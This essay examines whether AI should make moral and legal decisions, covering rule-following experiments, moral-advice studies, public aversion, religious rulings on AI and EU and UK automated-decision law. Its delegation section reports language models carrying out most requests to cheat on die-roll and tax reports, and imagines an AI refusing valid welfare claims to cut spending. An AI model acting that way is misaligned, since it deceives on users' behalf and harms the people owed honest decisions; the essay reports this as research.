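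The experiment is good evidence that the best models can apply a stated rule more reliably than judges working in a hurry. It gives much less reason to trust them with exceptions. A system that applied parole rules as strictly as GPT-5 applied the experiment's rules would probably refuse to release a dying prisoner if the rules did not mention his illness, and would do the same in every similar case. Posner and Saran leave open whether stricter rule-following makes the models better or worse judges than people. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon.

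### Moral advice

Researchers have also compared AI with people on moral questions that have no legal answer. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 US adults to rate explanations of why various acts were right or wrong. Without knowing who had written them, participants rated GPT-4's explanations above the human ones. But undergraduates wrote the human explanations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that participants were responding to the model's style.

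Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. People rated GPT-4o's advice above his. One weakness of the study is that some of the columns may have been in the model's training data (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*).

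Meincke and colleagues therefore used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4, the model they tested, was released. They also gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. Their 187 participants included business students, academics who work on ethics, and clergy. On average, participants found GPT-4's answers and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose between two unlabelled answers, they picked the AI's 57% of the time. The experts did so 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

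Ethicists and clergy found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's, which is impressive, and current models are much stronger. But useful advice is not necessarily correct, and a prisoner can't ignore a parole refusal the way someone who writes to a newspaper can ignore the reply. Raters in the studies also judged each answer separately, so the results could not show whether a model would give the same advice if the question came up again. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) treats such consistency as a basic requirement for a moral adviser and reports that an early version of ChatGPT did not meet it.

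### Honesty when people delegate

An AI that decides well in a test may still do harm if the people who instruct it behave worse than they would without it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

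| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to cheat when they do not have to say explicitly what they want. Someone who turns a dial towards profit, for example, does not have to tell the machine to lie. The result was much the same in a second experiment, where participants could choose whether to delegate.

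In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They asked for about as much cheating from people as from machines in the die game, and only slightly more from machines in a game about declaring income for tax. But human agents carried out only roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Warnings against dishonesty helped, and an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of each user's instructions, worked best.

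If a manager at a welfare office tells caseworkers to refuse valid claims, some of them will object. If the manager instead gives an AI the goal of cutting spending, the AI may refuse the same claims without anyone having ordered it to. This is a reason to make authorities write out the criteria an AI must apply, rather than give it a target. Losing caseworkers who would object is also a disadvantage of replacing them, and a comparison of accuracy would not show it.

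These were games for small sums, the participants were not officials, and the models are now old. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports more cooperation when people delegated their choices in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Whether people delegate to a machine probably matters less than what they can gain by delegating and how openly they must state their wishes.

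### What the public accepts

Even if an AI did better on all these measures, many people would not want it to decide. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In one, participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a given decision-maker to handle parole. A committee of experts and community representatives averaged 3.42, and a government supercomputer averaged 1.80. The researchers found similar gaps for driving, surgery and missile strikes.

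Fear of bad results does not fully explain why people prefer a human to make these decisions. In one story, a decision to operate saves a child from paralysis, yet participants still thought it more acceptable for a doctor to have made that decision (3.43) than for a computer (2.71). This seems to be partly because people believe machines have little ability to think and almost none to feel.

Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion:

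- **An advisory role:** Participants chose who should decide about the child's surgery. Of 100 people, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 4 chose the computer alone, and 32 chose the doctor without any AI advice.
- **Apparent emotion:** The computer spoke in an expressive voice and described itself as able to feel. This made no significant difference to how acceptable people found it.
- **Greater expertise:** When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when other participants rated just one of the two, a higher success rate made no significant difference.

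More recent evidence on whether this aversion has faded is mixed. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 participants, 72.6% of people who had seen only the dilemmas preferred a human expert's advice to ChatGPT's. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. The first group said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which advice was more useful, so some of the drop from 72.6% may come from the change of question. The smaller drop from 53.2% to 46.3% is better evidence of aversion to AI as such, since only the labels differed.

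By contrast, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that in a Swiss survey, support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% before the launch of ChatGPT to 26% after it. These figures are not directly comparable with Bigman and Gray's 32%, which came from a single medical story. Still, a sizeable minority has continued to reject AI even as an adviser, while the technology improved greatly. Familiarity with AI in general may change people's minds less than reading a good answer from it.

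### Is aversion a reason for a ban?

People's aversion to machines making moral decisions is arguably a reason not to replace the human, at least for public decisions. Courts and parole boards depend on people accepting decisions they dislike, and a more accurate system that nobody accepts may work worse than the one it replaced. Citizens are also entitled to choose who judges them. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate a machine judge they could not influence through appointments. The aversion persists even when people know that the machine decided well, so better information about results may not remove it. People may be objecting to a decision-maker that cannot understand what it is doing to someone, which is close to Susienka's argument about respect.

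The other answer is that governments should manage people's aversion to AI. People have strong aversions to many useful things, and Bigman and Gray mention vaccines as an example. Views that shift from 7% to 72% when people see two success rates side by side are a weak basis for a permanent rule. At the success rates in that study, a ban that required a doctor to decide would also lead to 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 cases, and some of the patients harmed would have preferred the computer. On this view, a hospital should publish the comparison, keep a doctor in charge at first, and let patients refuse the AI.

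How much weight to give a preference for human decisions depends largely on who would be worse off because of it. A patient who prefers a human doctor despite the greater risk can reasonably have that choice, just as people may refuse treatment altogether. Keeping a prisoner in jail because other people dislike the system that would have released him is harder to justify. In his case, the public's reasons matter more than how many people share them. If people are right that a machine cannot give a prisoner the respect he is owed, that is a reason for a human decision even if few people think so. If they are wrong, opposition from a large majority may still make an AI parole system unworkable for now, and a legislature could restrict it temporarily and reconsider when opinion or the evidence changes.

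## How religious authorities sort forbidden, supervised and permitted uses

Religious authorities have already written rules about which decisions people may hand over to an AI, and they often give reasons that would still apply if the AI were more accurate. Readers can learn from these rulings without sharing the faith behind them, because the people who wrote them had to decide whom to address, what to forbid and what to allow. Some of the wording they chose would cause the same problems in a statute.

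### Leo XIV on irreversible decisions

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, and the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* ranks encyclicals among the highest forms of that teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* can guide Catholics' consciences, but no court will enforce it. It may still affect patients of any faith, because Catholic hospital groups are looking to it for guidance on using AI.

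Leo bases his rules on the claim, in paragraph 99, that AI has no moral conscience. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* summarises his view of AI as advanced data processing that imitates the human intellect but has no body, emotions or spiritual capacity. For sensitive decisions about work, credit and access to services, he asks for responsibility at every stage (paragraphs 102 to 105).

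Leo's strictest rule, in paragraph 198, is that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He argues that moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. Paragraphs 199 and 200 deal with human control. According to *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a briefing from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB), Leo wants a clear chain of responsibility that leads to a person, lethal force that stays under responsible human control, and a shared international framework to curb the arms race.

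These decisions are reserved because paragraph 198 forbids people to entrust them to an AI, though it does not forbid consulting one. A signature alone would not satisfy Leo's reasons, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it has not used his conscience or recognised anyone on it as a person.

### How far "irreversible" reaches

Paragraph 198 appears in a passage on war, and the USCCB applies it only to war. On that reading, "otherwise irreversible" still adds to "lethal", because an attack on a dam or water supply may do irreparable damage without immediately killing anyone. Daniel Daly, a Catholic medical ethicist, also gives some support to a narrow reading. He told reporter Gina Christian, in *Pope Leo encyclical on AI shows need for humanity in healthcare* (2026), that the section on war is "very pointed" but that elsewhere Leo offers values, not ready-made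 solutions.

Leo's reasons apply beyond war, the subject of the passage they appear in, because conscience and recognition of the other person matter as much in a hospital or an immigration office as on a battlefield. Becket Gremmels, who heads theology and ethics at the hospital group CommonSpirit Health, applies them to medicine in Catholic Health World's *Pope Leo XIV’s recent encyclical illuminates how and why AI decision-makers must ...* (2026). Gremmels takes from the war section the principles that only humans should judge other humans and that only humans should have power over life and death. This extends the text, so someone who cites paragraph 198 as a Catholic ban on AI in deportation should present that as an argument from Leo's reasons.

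Suppose a legislature borrowed the phrase for a general law. Deportation can cause irreversible harm because some people face prison or death on arrival, even though a court can quash the order and the government can bring the person back. An official often can't tell in advance who faces that danger. The law would therefore have to cover every decision with a serious risk of irreversible harm, including the many that turn out to be harmless.

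End-of-life care shows why the broader word "irreversible" is useful. Catholic teaching distinguishes killing a patient from withdrawing a burdensome treatment and letting the illness take its course, so a rule about "lethal" decisions might not cover switching off a ventilator, while a rule about irreversible decisions would. It would treat keeping the ventilator on differently, because doctors could reconsider the next day. A hospital could in principle let an AI decide to continue treatment but not to end it. But nobody could undo the extra days of suffering for a patient who did not want them.

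The same problem affects parole, since a board that changes its mind cannot give back a year someone has spent in prison. Read literally, "irreversible" covers any decision that makes someone lose time, and nearly all decisions do. A drafter would need a narrower test, such as serious harm that no later decision could substantially repair, and would then have to say whether a year in prison meets it.

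Joseph Meaney, writing for the National Catholic Bioethics Center, welcomes many of the encyclical's points but thinks that its many images and ideas make it feel fragmented, and that in some ways the parts are better than the whole. He does not discuss paragraph 198, but it is a good example of this fragmentation because it states a general principle that appears only in a chapter on war.

### The Vatican's rule on medical treatment

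For end-of-life care, Catholics do not need to settle what paragraph 198 means, because an earlier text, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), covers the question directly. Two Vatican departments issued it with Pope Francis's approval. It is a doctrinal note, which carries less authority than an encyclical. The social ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a work also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI. It is mainly intended for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, though the departments hoped for a wider audience.

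The note says that decisions about treatment, and responsibility for them, "must always remain with the human person", and that nobody should ever delegate them to AI. But the Vatican sees great promise in AI that helps doctors with diagnosis, offers new treatments or brings care to isolated people. It objects when AI replaces the relationship between patients and those who care for them, because this could worsen the loneliness that often comes with illness.

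It is unclear whether a rule this broad covers automated insulin pumps, which adjust a diabetic patient's dose many times a day. Each adjustment is in some sense a decision about treatment. Probably few Catholic doctors would object to the pump. They could say that the doctor made the treatment decision by prescribing it, with limits on what it may do. That answer is sensible, but it could also let a hospital avoid the rule by describing almost any system as carrying out a decision that a doctor made when switching it on. A law would need to specify how much a doctor may decide in advance.

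The note also criticises the use of AI to choose who receives treatment when the choice rests predominantly on cost or efficiency. The objection is to the criteria, so much the same objection would apply to a committee of doctors that ranked patients in the same way.

Outside medicine, the strength of the wording varies. On weapons, the note repeats Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life and his call to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. On social and economic decisions that draw on a person's past behaviour, it quotes his advice to be "cautious" about delegating judgments to algorithms, and warns against letting them exclude mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. The note does not discuss parole, but parole seems closest to this second group, since these concerns are very close to what a parole board has to consider. On that basis,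 a Catholic legislator could defend either reserving parole decisions for humans or allowing AI under human supervision.

The rule is based on the view that only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences. Francis contrasted machines, which make technical choices among possibilities, with human beings, who can decide in their hearts. Weizenbaum drew nearly the same distinction with the terms reversed, saying that computers decide and people choose. The Vatican does not expect technical progress to change this, and says in a footnote that even an AI that seemed truly intelligent would still be merely functional. Elsewhere in the same document, though, it says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. That sounds more like a description of today's technology than a permanent truth, and an opponent could fairly ask which of the two the rule depends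 on.

The Vatican holds that people who use an AI and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. This addresses the responsibility gap by assigning responsibility in advance, much as Champagne and Tonkens proposed for military commanders. Although the Vatican's note also calls for accountability at each stage, it does not explain why a nurse with no power to change the system should be as responsible as the hospital that bought it.

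Daly's remarks about health insurance show how hard it is to sort AI uses by department. He regards administrative AI, including scheduling and insurance, as less of a threat to patients than clinical AI. Yet he also told Christian that AI is reportedly denying insurance claims at a staggering rate, hundreds at once, whereas a person would have to consider each case and would notice its complications. Patients can miss out on operations when their claims are refused. He objects partly because AI lacks prudence and partly because medical data underrepresent Black women and immigrants. Better data could correct only the second problem. Both objections apply more strongly to automated refusals than to automated payments.

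### Default permission in Islamic law

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), began from the opposite end. (Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence.) The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the council adopted in Doha that May, permits people to develop and use AI unless they breach one of six conditions:

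- The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- The AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It must protect information, and public and private rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
- Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

None of these conditions requires a human decision-maker. An AI that refused parole could meet all six if it respected prisoners' rights and kept good records. A critic would have to argue that a human hearing is one of the rights in the fourth condition, or that an automated refusal is a harm even when it is correct. The resolution settles neither point. It also leaves open whether AI could have legal personality, and the Academy asked for a study of that question.

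Islamic law generally starts from permission, so doing so for AI does not signal special approval. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs* (copies of the Quran), begins from the rule that everything is permissible unless there is evidence against it. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025) records that the Academy applied the same rule to video games at the same session. In practice, this method puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a prohibition.

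That could make it too easy to permit something because nobody has studied it. Another resolution from the session, on *istishab*, suggests a remedy. *Istishab* is the presumption that an existing ruling continues until evidence requires a change, and a jurist may rely on it only after a full effort to find such evidence. A government that adopted permission by default could impose a similar duty, requiring a welfare office, for example, to look for wrongful refusals before relying on the absence of complaints.

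The Academy's power to bind anyone is less clear than its language suggests. In a resolution on Islamic finance, the council called its decisions a "supreme Sharī‘ah reference" for OIC member states and Muslim communities worldwide, and told the religious boards of Islamic financial institutions to follow them. An Islamic bank's religious board therefore has direct instructions, but a parole board in a member state would ordinarily answer to national law, and the six conditions would affect it only if the state adopted them.

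### Why an AI may not issue a fatwa

The Egyptian rulings are much more specific. A fatwa is an answer to a question about Islamic law, given by a qualified scholar called a mufti. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* explains that a fatwa guides people on religious and ethical matters but is not legally binding. It can still change someone's life, and in *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, worries about people who act immediately when a chatbot tells them that a marriage is invalid or that a divorce has taken effect.

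In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Dar Al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa institution, holds that AI is permissible in principle and that the morality of using it depends on the purpose, but that relying on it to obtain a fatwa is impermissible. ‘Ayyad says an AI may still find texts, summarise scholars' positions, translate, and help people formulate a question before they put it to a scholar. He adds that a teenager who asks an AI about religion has not necessarily done anything wrong, but should take a serious personal or family matter to a qualified person.

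Dar Al-Ifta gives several grounds for its ruling, only some of which depend on the limits of current AI. It finds that AI sometimes gives wrong or contradictory answers, lacks a sound method and cannot assess the information it starts from. It adds that rulings based on custom have to change with time, place and circumstances, and that no current application is flexible enough for this. Better systems could meet these objections, and because the page is undated, it is unclear which systems Dar Al-Ifta had tried. But the ruling also lists what a mufti must be, including a legally accountable Muslim who is honest, upright and of sound mind, and an AI would not meet that description just by giving accurate answers.

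The term "legally accountable" is based on *ahliyyah*, or legal capacity. In a resolution on mental illness at its Doha session, the Academy defined *ahliyyah* as a person's competence to bear rights and obligations and to act validly. Its two parts are capacity for obligation, which is the ability to have rights and duties at all, and capacity for performance, which depends on being able to understand what the law requires and act on it. A newborn has rights, such as inheritance, but lacks the capacity for performance.

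Applied to AI, the argument is that a mufti must answer for a ruling, that only someone with legal capacity can answer for anything, and that an AI has no such capacity. ‘Ayyad does not use the technical term, but he says that an AI does not take on the religious accountability that comes with issuing a fatwa. Critics are most likely to challenge the claim about capacity for performance, because people can test understanding and recent systems show a good deal of it. The reply is that the Academy defines capacity as belonging to a person, so an AI lacks it however much it understands. That reply is consistent, but the definition was written for human patients, and someone who doubts it will want a reason for it.

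Even if the argument succeeds, it determines only who may issue the ruling, not which tools that person may use. *Fatwā and AI*, a literature-based study of how AI affects the mufti's role, favours a partnership on this basis, in which AI makes fatwas quicker and easier to obtain while a human mufti considers the context. Jordan's fatwa authority, the General Iftaa' Department, also addresses the question in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*. Its references include a manual on the conduct of muftis by the medieval jurist al-Nawawi and 2025 research on ChatGPT.

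In a further Egyptian ruling in January 2026, Dar Al-Ifta forbade people to rely "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). The journalist Huda Ata reports in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* that ‘Ayyad reserved interpretation for people trained in the recognised methods. A scholar may presumably consult an AI and then exercise judgment. But "entirely" creates the same gap as "solely" in European data protection law. The training requirement narrows that gap, but a trained scholar who glances at the AI's interpretation and approves it has technically not relied on it entirely.

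### Protestant, Jewish and Buddhist statements

Protestants have no equivalent of a pope, so their statements usually bind only those who choose to sign. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories welcome AI as a tool in medicine and at work, but deny that people may hand over their moral responsibility to any AI, including future ones, or that AI should ever receive the governing authority that God gave to human beings. If granting parole exercises governing authority, as it seems to, this principle reserves parole decisions for humans more directly than anything in *Antiqua et Nova*. It could also cover a tax office's automatic penalty for a late return, which few people would call morally sensitive.

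In Conservative Judaism, a committee of the Rabbinical Assembly publishes legal opinions, though each rabbi remains the authority for their own congregation. In 2019 it approved Rabbi Daniel Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, which considers, under Jewish law (halakhah), whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, whether autonomous systems should make life-or-death decisions, and whether a robot could perform a commandment. Under the Mishnah, the earliest major collection of rabbinic law, someone who is not obliged to perform a commandment cannot fulfil it on behalf of others. If an AI has no obligations, then it cannot fulfil a commandment for someone else. This resembles the Islamic argument from capacity, but it applies to religious duties, and extending it to a secular judge or doctor would require a further argument.

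Buddhism has no central office that could issue a ruling for all Buddhists. Buddhist leaders joined representatives of other religions in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Hiroshima in July 2024. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched it in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and other partners. Its principles include transparency, inclusion and responsibility, but it does not list decisions that AI may not make. A distinctively Buddhist rule might start from the teaching that the moral character of an act comes from the intention behind it. The intentions of the people who deploy an AI would then matter most. This would support holding them responsible, but would not by itself show that they must decide every case in person.

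### What the rulings have in common

Most of these authorities generally permit AI but reserve certain acts for people. They differ in how precisely they specify those acts and in whether more capable AI would give them reason to reconsider.

| Ruling | What it reserves for people | Would a better AI change it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraph 198 | Lethal and irreversible decisions, at least in war | No, since its ground is conscience |
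| *Antiqua et Nova*, on health care | Decisions about a patient's treatment | Probably not |
| Resolution 258 | Nothing by name | It could make the six conditions easier to meet |
| Egyptian ruling on fatwas | The fatwa itself | It would remove the objections about quality, but not the one about accountability |
| *Evangelical Statement of Principles* | Governing authority and moral responsibility | No |

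Resolution 258 is an exception to the pattern because it regulates purposes and effects without specifying who must decide. Someone who wants to reserve certain decisions for humans can cite the Egyptian rulings as Islamic authority, but not the Academy.

The traditions also disagree about which people may take the reserved step. Leo contrasts humans with machines, and paragraph 198 requires only that the decision-maker be human. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta also requires the person to be qualified, so an untrained person may not issue a fatwa either. Dar Al-Ifta's approach is often the better model for a secular rule. A temporary clerk could satisfy a law that required "a human" to approve the removal of a child from a family, but not one that required an experienced social worker who had met the family.

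When muftis conclude that only muftis may issue fatwas, they may be protecting their own position, but they may also have grounds to fear an AI that a government controls. According to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*, Egypt announced an AI-assisted fatwa system in January 2020, and the government's interest in AI worsened an existing dispute with religious leaders over state interference in their work. The United Arab Emirates dropped its Virtual Ifta programme within two years as it turned to business uses of AI, while religious leaders in Iran have treated AI as another tool for clerics.

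Self-interest does not make the rulings wrong, and ‘Ayyad's position is only partly defensive. He accepts that AI can take over much of the searching and summarising that scholars do, and he tells religious institutions that warning people off the technology is not enough. His rule reserves decisions for qualified people, so it works best for those who can reach a good scholar. Someone in a remote village, or someone afraid to describe a violent marriage to anyone local, may have to choose between an AI's answer and none.

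## Drafting a legal ban

To turn a rule like Leo XIV's into law, a legislature would have to decide what to ban, how much AI involvement triggers the ban, which exceptions to allow and what happens to people who break it. The European Union has tried two kinds of ban. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids using AI for certain purposes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids certain decisions unless a person takes a real part in them.

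### What to ban

The simplest ban covers one kind of system, for example by barring language models from parole hearings. It is easy to understand, but it would also stop a parole board from using a language model to translate a prisoner's letter, and it would not cover whatever replaces language models.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act mostly bans using AI for certain purposes. Andrews reports in *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect* that the article has applied since February 2025 and that its list includes manipulative techniques, emotion detection in schools and workplaces, social scoring and crime prediction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law in the world to set such bans.

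Suppose a city scores its residents on their behaviour over several years, and refuses someone social housing because they often returned library books late. Article 5 forbids this, because the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. It also forbids treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, even in the same setting. It normally allows a bank to refuse a loan to someone who defaulted on earlier loans, because the data comes from a related setting and the refusal is justified and proportionate. The ban on the city's scheme would apply even if returning library books late really did predict unpaid rent. It would also apply if a housing officer reviewed every refusal, so the city could not get around it by having an officer sign off on refusals without checking them.

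Article 5 also forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics) or on personality traits. A tool that predicted reoffending from a prisoner's age, postcode and family background would probably break this rule, but probably not if it also considered violent incidents in prison. Elsewhere, the Act classes tools that predict reoffending "not solely" from profiling as high-risk, so authorities may use them under conditions. The ban also does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's part in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

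A list of forbidden purposes can only cover what its drafters thought of, so the European Commission has to review the EU's list every year. The first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), set two conditions for considering a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws must leave a gap. One member state suggested banning AI built to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other laws seemed to cover the risk. A ban on AI that refuses parole might fail the second condition too, because the EU already restricts automated decisions in criminal justice.

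The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses by itself, but only new legislation can change the list of bans. Legislators can still act fairly quickly when they agree. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, in 2026 they banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, and the bans took effect on 2 December.

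### The threshold word

Article 22 of the GDPR instead concerns how an organisation reaches a decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, it applies only when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects the person.

The word "solely" appears in both laws but has a different effect in each. An organisation can avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, and the AI Act's rule on crime prediction by adding a fact to the data. A drafter who copies the word into another law should check which of these loopholes it creates.

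Because a company can comply with Article 22 by adding a person to the decision, the article is in practice a duty to supervise. A company that uses software to refuse customers can keep the software and hire people to review the refusals. The main question is then how much those people must do. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidance in which the Dutch data protection authority requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system, so simply approving its decisions does not count.

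Organisations can also split a decision between them. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender denied credit to a consumer because of a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* explains that the consumer asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score and asked it to erase data. If only the lender had made a decision, the consumer would have had a weak claim against SCHUFA, the only company that knew how the score worked.

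The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would create a risk of circumvention. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", though Verfassungsblog points out that the Court relied on the German court's description for this and did not establish it independently. Both the credit agency and the lender therefore have to comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

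The ruling also settled an ambiguity in Article 22, which gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions. That wording could mean that the article protects only those who object. According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court read it as a prohibition in principle that applies without anyone having to invoke it. This helps people who don't know that software refused them.

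By the same reasoning, if parole board members sign refusals but follow an AI's recommendation almost every time, the recommendation may be the real decision. But "strongly" is hard to apply. A board that agrees with the AI in 97% of cases may be deferring to it, or the AI may be right in most of them. The company that sells the tool may not know how its customers use it, although its legal duties depend on that. A legislature could set a maximum rate of agreement, but a board could then overturn a few recommendations each month to stay below it.

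### The exceptions

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision in three situations:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly agreed to it.

None of these exceptions suits parole well. A prisoner has no contract with the board, and can hardly consent freely when the board controls their release. The exception for laws lets a government exempt itself from the ban, within limits. Helbing explains that, under SCHUFA, member states cannot decide in advance how the competing interests in a case should balance.

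Parole would probably fall under a separate EU directive on data in policing and criminal justice. Article 11 of that directive requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Drafters could limit a ban to adverse decisions, which would stop an AI from refusing parole but leave it free to grant parole. The argument from mercy supports this one-way authority. The directive's own wording does not preserve it, because "significantly affect" is broad enough to cover decisions to grant parole too.

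A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These exceptions therefore let human involvement come after the decision instead of before it. The right to contest is of little use to people who don't know why the decision went against them.

The Court of Justice dealt with that problem in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the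 explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy case by case.

For a prisoner, such an explanation might be that the AI would have recommended release if not for two disciplinary offences last year. The prisoner could then show that one was recorded in error. But the explanation would not show whether the offences deserved so much weight. A prisoner who thinks they did not is raising a moral objection, and someone needs to consider it.

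### From prohibition to permission

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since reversed this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions solely by automated means if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. The Act also lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, and so about which decisions these rules cover.

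For example, an employer in the EU that uses software to reject job applicants must fit within one of the three exceptions before it starts. In the UK, it can usually start at once, as long as rejected applicants can ask for a person to intervene. The safeguards look similar on paper, but the British version relies more on the people affected, and applicants who are busy, discouraged or unsure of their rights will often not ask. The UK change also benefits organisations, which no longer have to add a pointless human step to routine decisions that nobody wants to contest.

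In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change in the same direction. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would reword Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are permissible. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition that has limited exceptions. Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also resisted. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi later welcomed the proposal's removal from a draft of the first compromise text.

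A compromise from April 2026 kept the prohibition but clarified the contract exception, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank that could afford loan officers could still argue that it needs automatic refusals. The clarification is sensible in one respect, because a person could make almost any decision about a contract, so under a strict reading the exception would apply to almost nothing. But it also shows that a legislature can loosen a ban considerably by changing how an exception is read, while leaving the prohibition's wording intact.

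The Council agreed its overall negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament could not begin until it had settled its own position. Article 22 was therefore still in force in its original form.

### Penalties and who enforces them

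The AI Act sets its highest fines for breaches of the bans in Article 5: up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So far there is little experience of how the bans work when someone resists them. The Commission gained its powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In May 2026, the member states were still choosing their national authorities.

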